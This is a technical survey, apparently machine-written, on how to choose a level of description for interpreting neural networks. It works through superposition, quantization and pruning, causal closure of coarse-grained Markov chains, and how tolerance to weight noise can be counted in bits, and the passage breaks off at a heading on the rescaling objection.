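# Choosing the right level of abstraction for interpreting neural network computation

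## What a level of description is and why weight noise might reveal one

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers set automatically during training, rather than from instructions a person wrote. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of a model can read all of them and still learn almost nothing about why the model answers as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a network's internal computations produce its output.

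A level of description is a choice of variables, and of rules linking them, used to describe a network's computation. The variables could be single numbers, groups of them, or patterns spread across thousands, and a bad choice can make a simple mechanism look too complicated to understand. There is no agreed method for choosing the level. However, trained networks usually behave almost the same after someone slightly perturbs their weights, rounds them or deletes some of them. This might help with the choice, because if the fine detail matters so little, perhaps the right level is one that leaves it out.

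### A network small enough to write down

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network that fits on one line:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In the smallest version, the input x is a list of five numbers between 0 and 1. W is a table with two rows and five columns, and multiplying x by W reduces the five inputs to two numbers, h. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, expands the two numbers back into five. Then b adds a constant to each, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The network's task is to reproduce x.

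The ten entries of W and the five of b are the network's weights, which stay fixed while the network runs. The numbers in h and x′ are activations, which the network recomputes for each input. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. The loss measures how badly the network does. Here it is the sum of the squared gaps between each input and the matching output, each multiplied by a number for how important that input is. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss over many examples.

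Language models have the same ingredients in a larger arrangement called a transformer, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in detail. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations for each token. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back:

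h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here ℓ is the layer number, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention module, Attn, has added its output. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies by a table of weights, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies again. Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. A language model's loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next.

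### Candidates for the unit

The obvious way to divide a network is into the parts its architecture defines. A neuron is a single activation inside an MLP, just after the nonlinear function. An attention head is one of several parallel parts of an attention module, each with its own weights for choosing which positions to draw on and what to copy from them. Neither takes any work to find, which is one reason early interpretability research concentrated on neurons.

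Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 307,000 neurons. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the later model GPT-4 wrote short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, or under 2 percent. GPT-4 is an old model and a stronger one might do better, but it would have many more neurons left to explain. Whole layers are too coarse, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads are polysemantic too.

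The small network illustrates one possible reason training produces such untidy neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained it on inputs that were zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random. When the inputs were rarely zero, the network represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions in the plane of h and dropped the other three. When the inputs were mostly zero, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

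An example with weights set by hand shows how this works. Each arrow has length 1.203, and every entry of b is −0.447. When the first input is 1 and the rest are 0, the five outputs before ReLU are 1, 0, −1.62, −1.62 and 0. ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, so the network recovers the input exactly. But when the first and third inputs are both 1, their outputs are 0, while the second output, whose arrow lies between theirs, is 0.45. The scheme therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. The first entry of h rises with inputs one, two and five and falls with three and four, so it looks muddled when studied by itself, even though the five directions are evenly spaced.

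Another reason to distrust single entries of h is that rotating the whole pentagon by any angle changes nearly all ten entries of W, some of them a great deal, without changing WᵀW or any output. Apart from small complications, a transformer's residual stream can also be rotated without changing the outputs. The neurons in an MLP are at least special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but nothing singles out the individual entries of the residual stream.

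Researchers therefore shifted to studying directions in activation space. They usually call a direction a feature when it correlates with a concept and changing the activations along it alters the related behavior, but definitions vary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace as a feature and leave its meaning to be shown separately, while Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to one. To find features in a real model, researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds each activation pattern from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that this dictionary is not unique. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis,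 partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A circuit is a set of parts and the connections through which they jointly produce some behavior. In the induction circuit, for example, two attention heads work together to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. The parts of a circuit may be heads, MLPs or features, so anyone describing a circuit has to choose a unit first.

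All of these candidates except the circuit are found in the activations or the architecture. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights instead. Their method writes each table of weights as a sum of very simple tables, and groups of these form parameter components. It trains the pieces toward three goals: they should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should matter for any one input, and deleting any combination of the others should leave the output intact. In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the pieces it found in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Individual heads therefore seem to be the wrong units for dividing up attention, at least in that model.

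Some researchers defend even the single weight as a level of description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found one short description of what a weight is for in 12 to 31 percent of cases. However, they studied a sparse transformer, in which most weights are zero by design, unlike in ordinary language models.

Researchers seem to choose among these levels mostly by habit. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) calls the motivation for the field's abstractions weak and observes that researchers typically pick a level "rather arbitrarily", for instance because previous studies used it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) adds that papers often leave their basic causal units undefined. Sharkey and colleagues, a group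 of about thirty that includes staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, report broad agreement that how to decompose a network into atomic units "remains a central problem". *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) still lists the choice of units as a critical question.

### Levels in a computer

Computers are a good example of levels of description because engineers built the levels in on purpose. The lowest level is voltage. A typical transistor lets current flow if the voltage at its gate exceeds a threshold and blocks it otherwise. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (Ellis and Drossel, 2019) treats this rule as the point where physics starts to implement logic. If the threshold is 0.7 volts, then 1.0 and 1.1 volts have the same effect, so one can replace the voltage with a bit that is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. A map like this,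 which sends many detailed states to one less detailed state, is called a coarse-graining.

Bits follow their own rules. For example, a NAND gate, which is made of a few transistors, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Engineers wire these gates into adders, which allow machine code to include an instruction that adds one register to another. The program is a level above machine code and might contain the line c = a + b. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses this line to explain what makes something software. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. The program level is causally closed, which roughly means that its future depends only on its own variables, so finer detail wouldn't improve predictions of it.

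Suppose an engineer who had never seen a digital chip found that noise could shift its voltages by a tenth of a volt without affecting what the chip did next. That would be strong evidence that the chip works in bits, but no evidence of its adders. Going from gates to an adder means wiring parts into a module and hiding the insides, which Ellis and Drossel call black boxing and distinguish from coarse-graining.

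Deleting parts also has limits. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, down to its 3,510 transistors. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still start. For 1,565 transistors the removal made no difference, and for 1,560 it kept all three games from starting. Some removals affected only one game, even though the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and none is specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. The experiment gave hardly a hint of those functions.

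### Noise, rounding and deletion in the weights

Weight noise is a small random number ε, of a stated typical size, added to each weight w. A network's tolerance is how far its weights or activations can change before a stated behavior changes by more than a stated amount.

Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values. In the symmetric scheme that *SchurQuant* (2026) describes, one picks a step size a and computes

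z = clip(round(w/a), −8, 7),  ŵ = a·z

where clip moves anything outside the range to the nearer end. The computer stores the whole number z and calculates with ŵ in place of w. Take a weight from the pentagon network, 0.372, and a step of 0.18. Dividing gives 2.07, which rounds to 2, so the network now runs with 0.36. The error is 0.012. Without clipping it can never exceed half a step, here 0.09.

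Real quantization formats use one step size for a whole block of weights. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) describes a common format with blocks of 32. It also models the rounding error as random noise whose variance falls about fourfold with each extra bit, which is why quantization can be treated as a kind of weight noise. The error is not strictly random, because the same weight with the same step size always rounds the same way. Quantization is also not unusual. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format, according to the page for the converted version, *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*.

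Pruning is more drastic: it sets weights to zero, or removes entire neurons, heads or layers.

Suppose we round all ten entries of W in the pentagon network with the step of 0.18, leave b alone, and feed in 1 for a single input. The matching output, which was exactly 1, is now between 0.85 and 1.14 depending on the input, and no other output exceeds 0.01. Rounding therefore changes nothing if the behavior of interest is which output is largest, but the values themselves are off by up to 15 percent. Pruning does more harm here. Setting just one weight to zero, the 0.372 in the second arrow, lowers the matching output for the second input to 0.86 and raises the third output, which should be zero, to 0.36.

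### The argument in five steps

Every explanation leaves out some detail. *Dmitry's Koan* remarks that no interpretability researcher wants to account for every bit of accumulated noise, and someone who showed that a network approximates a clean algorithm would hardly worry about the last decimal places. One appealing idea is that the network's tolerance of weight noise shows which details to drop, and therefore which units to study. The argument for this has five steps, each building on the one before, and any of them can fail.

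1. Behavior barely changes when the weights change by less than some amount. This may hold for random changes and typical inputs, and fail for changes that someone picks to do damage or for inputs that rarely occur.

2. So finer differences in the weights make no difference to behavior. Differences that are harmless one at a time may do harm together.

3. So a description that omits them predicts behavior equally well. Two networks can have the same average score and still give different answers to particular questions.

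4. Such a description is causally closed. Closure concerns states that change while the network runs, which are the activations, whereas the weights stay fixed throughout.

5. Its variables are the units to interpret. A table of rounded weights is still a table of weights, and it may fit neurons, directions and parameter components equally well.

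## When a coarse description is causally closed

The fourth step of that argument depends on causal closure, which this report has so far defined only roughly. Rosas and colleagues define it exactly for any process that passes through states over time. An example with four states is enough to show what their definition requires.

### A chain with four states

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. This table gives the next-state probabilities for one such chain, with one row for each present state. The last two columns give the totals for block A (states 1 and 2) and block B (states 3 and 4).

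| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

States 1 and 2 have quite different transition probabilities, but both lead to block A with probability 0.7. States 3 and 4 both lead to A with probability 0.4. Someone who knows only the current block can therefore predict the next block as well as someone who knows the exact state. The sequence of blocks is itself a two-state Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities however the four-state chain starts. Mathematicians call a chain with this property strongly lumpable with respect to the blocks.

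If the second row is changed to 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, state 2 leads to A with probability 0.5 while state 1 still leads there with probability 0.7, so closure fails. Someone who sees only that the chain is in A has to use the long-run average probability of staying there, 0.63. Remembering earlier blocks helps a little, but no record of them is as good as knowing the state. A chain that has just arrived from B is in state 1 about 80 percent of the time, so it stays in A with probability 0.66, and this falls toward 0.6 the longer it stays. Splitting A into its two states doesn't restore closure, because states 3 and 4 lead to state 1 with different probabilities. Of the descriptions that still show which block the chain is in, only the full chain is closed.

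### Causal states and two machines

Many processes depend on more than their present state, so Rosas and colleagues work with whole histories. Write X for the detailed process and Z for the coarse one, where Z is some function of X. In the example X is the state and Z is the block. Two histories of X belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything X might do afterwards:

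x_{≤t} ~ x′_{≤t} if and only if p(x_{>t} | x_{≤t}) = p(x_{>t} | x′_{≤t}) for every future x_{>t}

Here x_{≤t} is the history up to time t and x_{>t} is what follows. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-machine of X, the simplest model that predicts X as well as the full history does. Shalizi and Moore explain in *What Is a Macrostate?* that any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well is a finer version of the causal states.

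The same recipe applied to Z gives the ε-machine of Z, which uses coarse histories alone. Rosas and colleagues add a hybrid, the υ-machine (upsilon, for "underlying"). It groups detailed histories by what they predict about the coarse future:

x_{≤t} ~ x′_{≤t} if and only if p(z_{>t} | x_{≤t}) = p(z_{>t} | x′_{≤t}) for every future z_{>t}

The υ-machine therefore keeps exactly the detail that matters to Z, whether or not Z records it.

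In the original chain, the ε-machine of X has four causal states because no two rows of the table are the same. The υ-machine has only two, one for each block, and so does the ε-machine of Z. After the change to row 2, the υ-machine needs all four states. The ε-machine of Z needs infinitely many, because each further step in A slightly changes the forecast. So a coarser description of a process can require a more complicated model than the full process does.

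### Three kinds of closure

A coarse process is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the detailed past does:

I(z_{≤t}; z_{>t}) = I(x_{≤t}; z_{>t})

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The coarse process is causally closed if its ε-machine and υ-machine coincide, with their states matching one to one. The coarse past then contains every difference that matters to the coarse future. The coarse process is computationally closed if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of the detailed process X. Simplifying the theory of the detailed process then gives a theory of the coarse one.

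Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, which is a little surprising because informational closure compares amounts of information, while causal closure compares structures. They also prove that both imply computational closure if Z depends only on the current state of X.

Computational closure does not imply causal closure. In one counterexample, states 1 and 3 of a Markov chain each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, while states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The coarse description records only whether the chain is in block {1, 2} or block {3, 4}. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of blocks looks like tosses of a fair coin. Its ε-machine has a single state, which is a coarse-graining of any ε-machine, so the blocks are computationally closed. But the exact state determines the next block with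 certainty, so someone who saw only the blocks would miss one bit of predictive information at every step. Establishing causal closure therefore requires comparing the coarse description with the detailed one, however well or badly the coarse one predicts its own future.

A third theorem shows that, under mild conditions, the closed levels of a process correspond to the strongly lumpable groupings of its causal states. Existing algorithms that search for lumpable groupings can therefore search for closed levels too. They won't find many, because most ways of merging states destroy the Markov property.

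These definitions use probabilities and don't mention experiments, so the word "causal" needs some care. According to Rosas and colleagues, causal states support claims about interventions only when X is fully observed. People who study artificial networks can usually meet that condition because they can record every activation, but neuroscientists rarely can. *Emergence* (2025), a review, paraphrases causal closure as the ability to control a system at the coarse level without any lower-level information. It also describes the relationship between the three closures and novelty, another common definition of emergence, as unclear.

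### From chains to layers

A trained network working on one input also passes through a sequence of states, one for each layer. Let x_l be all the activations at layer l, including those at every token position, because attention moves information between positions. The weights determine a function F_l that turns x_l into x_{l+1}. A coarse description consists of a map f_l for each layer, which turns that layer's activations into a macro state. The maps are closed if equal macro states always lead to equal macro states:

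f_l(x) = f_l(x′) implies f_{l+1}(F_l(x)) = f_{l+1}(F_l(x′))

Then there is a rule G_l that computes the next macro state from the current one alone, so that f_{l+1}(F_l(x)) = G_l(f_l(x)). This is the deterministic version of strong lumpability, where everything in one block goes to the same block. The lumpability theorems don't carry over automatically, because they assume discrete states and a process whose statistics stay the same over time, whereas activations are close to continuous and every layer has its own weights.

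Suppose, for example, that a layer has activations a, b and c, and the next layer computes ReLU(2a + 2b − c) and ReLU(a + b + 3c). Both outputs depend only on a + b and c, so a description that keeps those two numbers, and keeps the next layer in full, is closed. If the first weight were 2.1 instead of 2, the description would no longer be exactly closed. When c = 0, the pairs a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1 have the same sum, but the first output would be 2.1 for one and 2 for the other.

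Rosas and colleagues work through a neural example of their own, the Hopfield network, which is a simple model of memory. It has n units, each either +1 or −1, and stores m patterns in its weights through the formula

w_{ij} = (1/n) Σ_μ p_i^μ p_j^μ

where p_i^μ is the value of unit i in pattern μ. The overlap Z^μ = (1/n) Σ_i p_i^μ x_i measures how closely the present state resembles pattern μ. It equals 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. Substituting the formula for the weights shows that the total input to unit j is Σ_μ p_j^μ Z^μ. Every unit's next value therefore depends on the present state only through the overlaps. In a network with 1,000 units and five patterns, five numbers predict the future overlaps as well as all 1,000 units do.

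This is encouraging for anyone who thinks that neurons are the wrong units, since each overlap is a direction spread across the whole network. But someone chose the patterns and wrote them into the weights, so the example doesn't involve finding structure that training produced. Closure also doesn't single out the five overlaps, because any five independent mixtures of them carry the same information and are also closed. Closure determines which states a description may merge, but not which variables should label the result, so the problem of rotated directions in the residual stream remains.

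### Weights and states

The weights belong to F_l and the activations make up x_l. Closure is a property of groupings of activations, which merge states. Grouping weights, for instance by rounding them, merges mechanisms, treating many slightly different networks as one. In the four-state chain, the table of probabilities corresponds to the weights and the current state to the activations. One could round every entry in the table and still have four states, or merge states 1 and 2 without rounding anything.

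A network can tolerate weight noise even when a given coarse description of it isn't closed. Suppose a layer computes y = a + b from two positive activations, and the coarse description rounds every activation to the nearest whole number. Raising one of the weights from 1 to 1.05 changes y by at most 5 percent. But the pairs (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4) both round to (0, 0), while their sums, 0.2 and 0.8, round to 0 and 1. The same macro state can lead to two different macro states, so the rounded description isn't closed.

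Exact closure is easy to destroy. If state 2 in the original chain led to A with probability 0.69 instead of 0.7, the blocks would behave almost the same, but they would no longer be exactly closed. Random noise in the table would almost always break exact closure, because it requires exact equalities between rows. For a network that tolerates random weight noise, we can usually hope only for a level that stays approximately closed across the range of the noise.

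Closure does guarantee one kind of tolerance, because changing a mechanism makes no difference at a closed level as long as the totals for the blocks stay the same. For example, the first row of the table could change substantially, to 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the two-state chain would be the same because the block totals would still be 0.7 and 0.3. But the argument from weight noise runs the other way, from tolerance to closure, and random noise does not preserve the totals.

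Coarse-graining the mechanism can still be useful. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) merges neurons in the same layer if they have nearly the same bias and receive nearly the same total weight from each group of neurons in the previous layer. This closely resembles the lumpability condition, with weights in place of probabilities. If the match is exact, the merged neurons always have equal activations, and the smaller network computes the same thing. Matching weights therefore give a closed description of states, but this is a much more specific condition than general tolerance of noise.

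During training, the weights change at every step, so they do count as states. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) presents an exact closure theorem for this case and tests its equations on a ReLU network. The aim is to find a few large-scale quantities whose changes one can predict without tracking every weight. Such quantities would describe how a network learns, but not necessarily how the trained network gets from an input to an answer.

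### Why closure does not choose a level

Every process has at least two closed descriptions: the full description, which leaves nothing out, and the constant map, which assigns every state the same macro state, so the future macro state is always known. Shalizi and Moore note that the constant map captures nothing important about the system.

There can be many closed levels between these extremes. Rosas and colleagues show that the closed levels of a process form a lattice, which orders them by coarseness from the full description to the constant map. One example is a random walk on a network of tightly connected communities. The walker's exact position is one closed level, the community it is in is a coarser one, and the size of that community is coarser still. All three are correct, and closure provides no reason to prefer any of them.

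Closed levels can also be useless. Consider a cellular automaton made of a ring of cells, each on or off. A cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbors are on now. Whether the total number of "on" cells is odd or even never changes, so this single bit is a closed level. But computing it requires inspecting every cell, and it reveals almost nothing about the pattern. A simpler example from Rosas and colleagues is a process with two parts, one of which is pure noise. The noise is closed because nothing predicts it, so nothing predicts it better than its own past does.

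One remedy is to count two coarse-grainings as the same computation if their ε-machines are equivalent. The ε-machine of pure noise has one state, as does that of the constant map, so the noise counts as computationally trivial. This simplifies the lattice a great deal.

Networks have a closed level that is more troublesome. None of these papers gives the following construction, but it is easy to check. Let N_l be the function that all the layers from l onward compute together, so that N_l(x_l) is the network's output. Now use N_l itself as the map f_l. The macro state at every layer is then "the output that will result". Running layer l and then the rest is the same as running everything from layer l onward:

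N_{l+1}(F_l(x)) = N_l(x)

Two states with the same value of N_l lead to states with the same value of N_{l+1}, so the maps are closed. The rule G_l copies the macro state from one layer to the next.

Suppose we define a network's macro state as the answer it will eventually give. A network adding 3 and 4 is then in state "7" at the first layer, before it has combined the two numbers. This description predicts the answer perfectly but doesn't explain how the network computes it, because the map from activations to macro states already includes all the computation. We can't work out the macro state without running the rest of the network.

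A description that tracks only "the output that will result" is the coarsest closed level that predicts the output, so asking for that level doesn't rule it out. Any closed description that predicts the output must separate states that lead to different outputs, and this one makes no other distinctions. Comparing machines doesn't rule it out either, because Rosas and colleagues count a conserved quantity that can take several values as real computation, in the form of information storage, and "the output that will result" is such a quantity.

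*Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) is more optimistic. It distinguishes computation from arbitrary relabeling by whether the coarse-graining preserves transitions. This test works reasonably well for a map fixed in advance, because most such maps fail it. The paper also uses the same map at all times, and one could require this of a transformer, since the residual stream has the same format at every layer. The requirement would often exclude the output map, which generally differs between layers. But if activations at different layers never overlap, a single map can identify the layer from the activations and apply the matching N_l.

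Shalizi and Moore accept that the choice of level depends partly on the observer. Thermodynamics and hydrodynamics both describe the same fluid correctly, so there can't be one right level for it. They propose starting from the quantities one can observe and cares about, then adding distinctions until the description predicts its own future. For given starting quantities, they say, there is a unique coarsest result. In a network, however, if a researcher starts from the final output alone and groups activations by what they predict, the result is the output map again. To get an explanation, the researcher must also specify intermediate quantities or restrict the maps, for instance to linear functions or to ones that take little computation. Rosas and colleagues leave the amount of computation the map requires to future work. Intervention tests have the same problem when they allow unrestricted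 maps.

### Approximate closure and accumulating errors

Trained networks will seldom satisfy exact equalities, so in practice we look for approximate closure, where the full state adds little information about the next macro state once the current macro state is known. The altered four-state chain is nearly closed in this sense, because knowing the exact state removes at most 0.014 of the about 0.96 bits of uncertainty about the next block. This figure is an average, and particular predictions can be much worse. From state 2, the chain goes to A with probability 0.5, but the best forecast from the current block alone is 0.63.

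How such an error changes over time depends on the system. In this chain it fades, because the starting state gradually matters less. Two steps after state 2, the true probability of being in A is 0.47 and the forecast is 0.55, so the error has dropped from 0.13 to 0.08. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) studies chains that can't be lumped exactly. It shows that an existing bound on the error is tight, in general, for the probabilities at a given time, but not for the long-run probabilities.

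A network's layers may instead amplify errors. Let e_l be the error in the macro state at layer l, δ the most new error that a layer can add, and L the largest factor by which the macro rule can magnify a difference. Then

e_{l+1} ≤ L·e_l + δ

With no error at the start, the error after n layers is at most δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^{n−1}). If δ is 0.01 and there are 50 layers, this bound is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1, and 11.6 for L = 1.1. A small change in how strongly the layers magnify differences can therefore determine whether the coarse description is still useful at the output.

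*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* derives a bound of the same form for merged neurons. Its amplification factor is the product of the steepness of the activation function, the number of neurons in the previous layer and a norm of the weights. For ReLU, 1,000 neurons and a norm of 0.1, the factor is 100 per layer. This is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel, but a bound this loose is of little use, so one has to measure how errors actually grow.

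### Learning an approximately closed level

Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that applying their theory to data from large systems is not straightforward, mainly because very large ε-machines are hard to estimate. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) instead train an auxiliary network to find an approximately closed level in a language model. They follow the model from token to token rather than from layer to layer. The detailed state is the activations at one middle layer for all the tokens so far. An encoder compresses this state into 128 numbers, and a predictor uses them to forecast the 128 numbers at the next token. Both are trained to make these forecasts accurate.

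The experiments used two models, GPT-OSS-20B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with math solutions and simple stories as text. The score was R², the share of the variation in the next macro state that is predictable from the present one. The learned macro states scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The best of the alternatives, which included raw activations and sparse autoencoder features, scored between 0.57 and 0.79. Activations compressed to 128 numbers with a standard statistical method still scored lower than the learned states, so small size alone doesn't explain the learned states' higher scores. Slow change doesn't explain them either, since features trained by another method to vary slowly scored no better than the standard compression.

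This is good evidence that language models have approximately closed levels, but weaker evidence about which level matters. Each representation had to predict its own future, and only this encoder was trained for exactly that, so it could raise its score by encoding quantities that are easy to predict. A constant encoder would even satisfy the training objective perfectly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoid that outcome by training the predictor to match the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. An R² of 0.92 also leaves 8 percent of the variation unexplained at each token, so the level isn't fully closed. The method handles this in a practical way, by recomputing the macro state from the activations when necessary.

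Ustaomeroglu and Qu sorted the macro states from GPT-OSS-20B's math solutions into 64 clusters and then into 12 groups. The groups tracked recognizable phases of a solution, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking a result. They chose the numbers 64 and 12 partly to keep the output readable, and say that other values would give a finer or coarser summary. To predict sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user who is wrong, they trained separate encoders on conversations with Qwen models. Macro states learned without labels did better than chance but were fairly weak predictors. Adding labeled examples of sycophancy to the training produced different macro states that predicted it better. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the same activations have different effective descriptions for different phenomena, as one would expect if closure doesn't determine the level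 of description.

The clusters from the math solutions can also be used to steer GPT-OSS-20B. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one by one, but when steered toward a cluster for recalling known formulas, it used n(n+1)/2. For the numbers from 1 to 61, it used the formula without steering, and no amount of steering made it add them one by one. In a broader test, steering toward a cluster for resolving ambiguity produced the intended behavior in 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 for steering with sparse autoencoder features.

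The steering results suggest that the macro states have some causal influence, but they don't establish closure. Steering changes the full activations, so the new behavior could come from effects other than the change in macro state. A more direct test would substitute different activations with the same macro state and check whether the next macro state stays the same. The results also come from only one middle layer per model, and the closure test used runs without random sampling. The method summarizes phases of a response, so it doesn't identify which neurons, directions or parameter components carry out the computation within each phase.

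## How much weight noise a network tolerates, and how to count it

The argument from weight noise starts with a network whose behavior barely changes when its weights are perturbed. To draw conclusions from this, we first have to quantify "barely". The obvious measure depends on an arbitrary choice of how to parameterize the network, and attempts to fix this lead to a count in bits.

### Noise and curvature

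Suppose training has reached a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss L. Now add independent random noise ε_i to each weight w_i, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For small noise, the loss is approximately

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σ_i g_i ε_i + ½ Σ_{i,j} H_{ij} ε_i ε_j

Here g_i is the slope of the loss along weight i, and the Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. At a minimum every slope is zero. The average of ε_i ε_j is zero when i and j differ and σ² when they are the same, so only the diagonal of H matters:

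E[L(w + ε)] − L(w) ≈ ½σ² Tr(H)

The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries. If it is 200, noise of 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.01, and doubling the noise quadruples that increase.

This is an average, and changes in some directions can do far more damage. If a network has a million weights and its loss curves in only one direction, with curvature 100, noise of 0.01 per weight raises the loss by 0.005 on average, because almost all of the noise goes in harmless directions. Someone who wanted to degrade the model could put the same total change into the one harmful direction and raise the loss a million times more, as far as the approximation holds. The trace would also be 100 if all million directions had curvature 0.0001, so you can't tell from the trace how the curvature is distributed.

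The formula can also fail. If the loss along some weight is w⁴, its second derivative at zero is zero, so the formula predicts no damage, but the noise actually raises the loss by 3σ⁴ on average. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) stress in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that a neural network's loss is generally not quadratic near its minima.

### From noise to bits

A weight that tolerates noise can be specified less precisely, so it takes fewer bits. If a weight lies in a range of width r and errors of about σ do no harm, only about r/σ values are worth distinguishing, and specifying one takes about log₂(r/σ) bits. For example, a weight between −2 and 2 that tolerates noise of 0.25 has 16 such values and needs 4 bits. If it tolerates noise of 1, it needs only 2 bits. A network with 1,000 4-bit weights and 9,000 2-bit weights takes about 22,000 bits, compared with 160,000 at 16 bits per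 weight.

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) turned this idea into a training method. In its setup, a sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, followed by the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the correct ones. According to the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Noisier weights take fewer bits to send, but they cause larger errors, so the corrections take more bits.

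It may seem odd that noisy weights are cheaper, since the sender still has to transmit some exact value. Hinton and van Camp answer this with what they call the "bits back" argument. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick an exact value w from the noise distribution Q. Encoding w with a distribution P that both sides agreed on beforehand costs −log P(w), plus a term for the number of decimal places. Once the receiver has the weights and the corrections, they can rerun the sender's training, work out Q and recover the random bits. Those bits were a free extra message, worth −log Q(w) plus the same term for decimal places, so they count as a refund. On average the net cost is

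∫ Q(w) log[Q(w)/P(w)] dw

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If Q and P are bell curves with centers μ_Q and μ_P and widths σ_Q and σ_P, it equals

log(σ_P/σ_Q) + [σ_Q² − σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²] / (2σ_P²)

The first term is log₂(r/σ) again, apart from the choice of units, with the width of P as the range r. Suppose P has center 0 and width 1. A weight of 0.5 then takes 2.8 bits if it tolerates noise of 0.1, and 1.8 bits if it tolerates noise of 0.2. A weight whose noise distribution is the same as P takes 0 bits.

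In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper later expanded into a 1997 journal article, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted a method that didn't depend on choosing a good P. They fix a tolerable error and draw a box around the current weights within which the error stays tolerable. The half-width Δ_i is how far weight i can move in either direction, even as the other weights move within the box. Describing the weights takes −Σ log Δ_i bits, up to a constant, so a larger box means fewer bits. They call large connected regions of tolerable error flat minima, and argue that networks found there should do better on new data.

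In one test, networks learned to classify points from 200 noisy examples, where even the best possible classifier would be wrong 9.27 percent of the time. Ten networks trained in the usual way had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained to enlarge the box were at most 0.25 points above it. The method also effectively switched off all but one of the hidden neurons, and the task needed only one.

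### The rescaling objection

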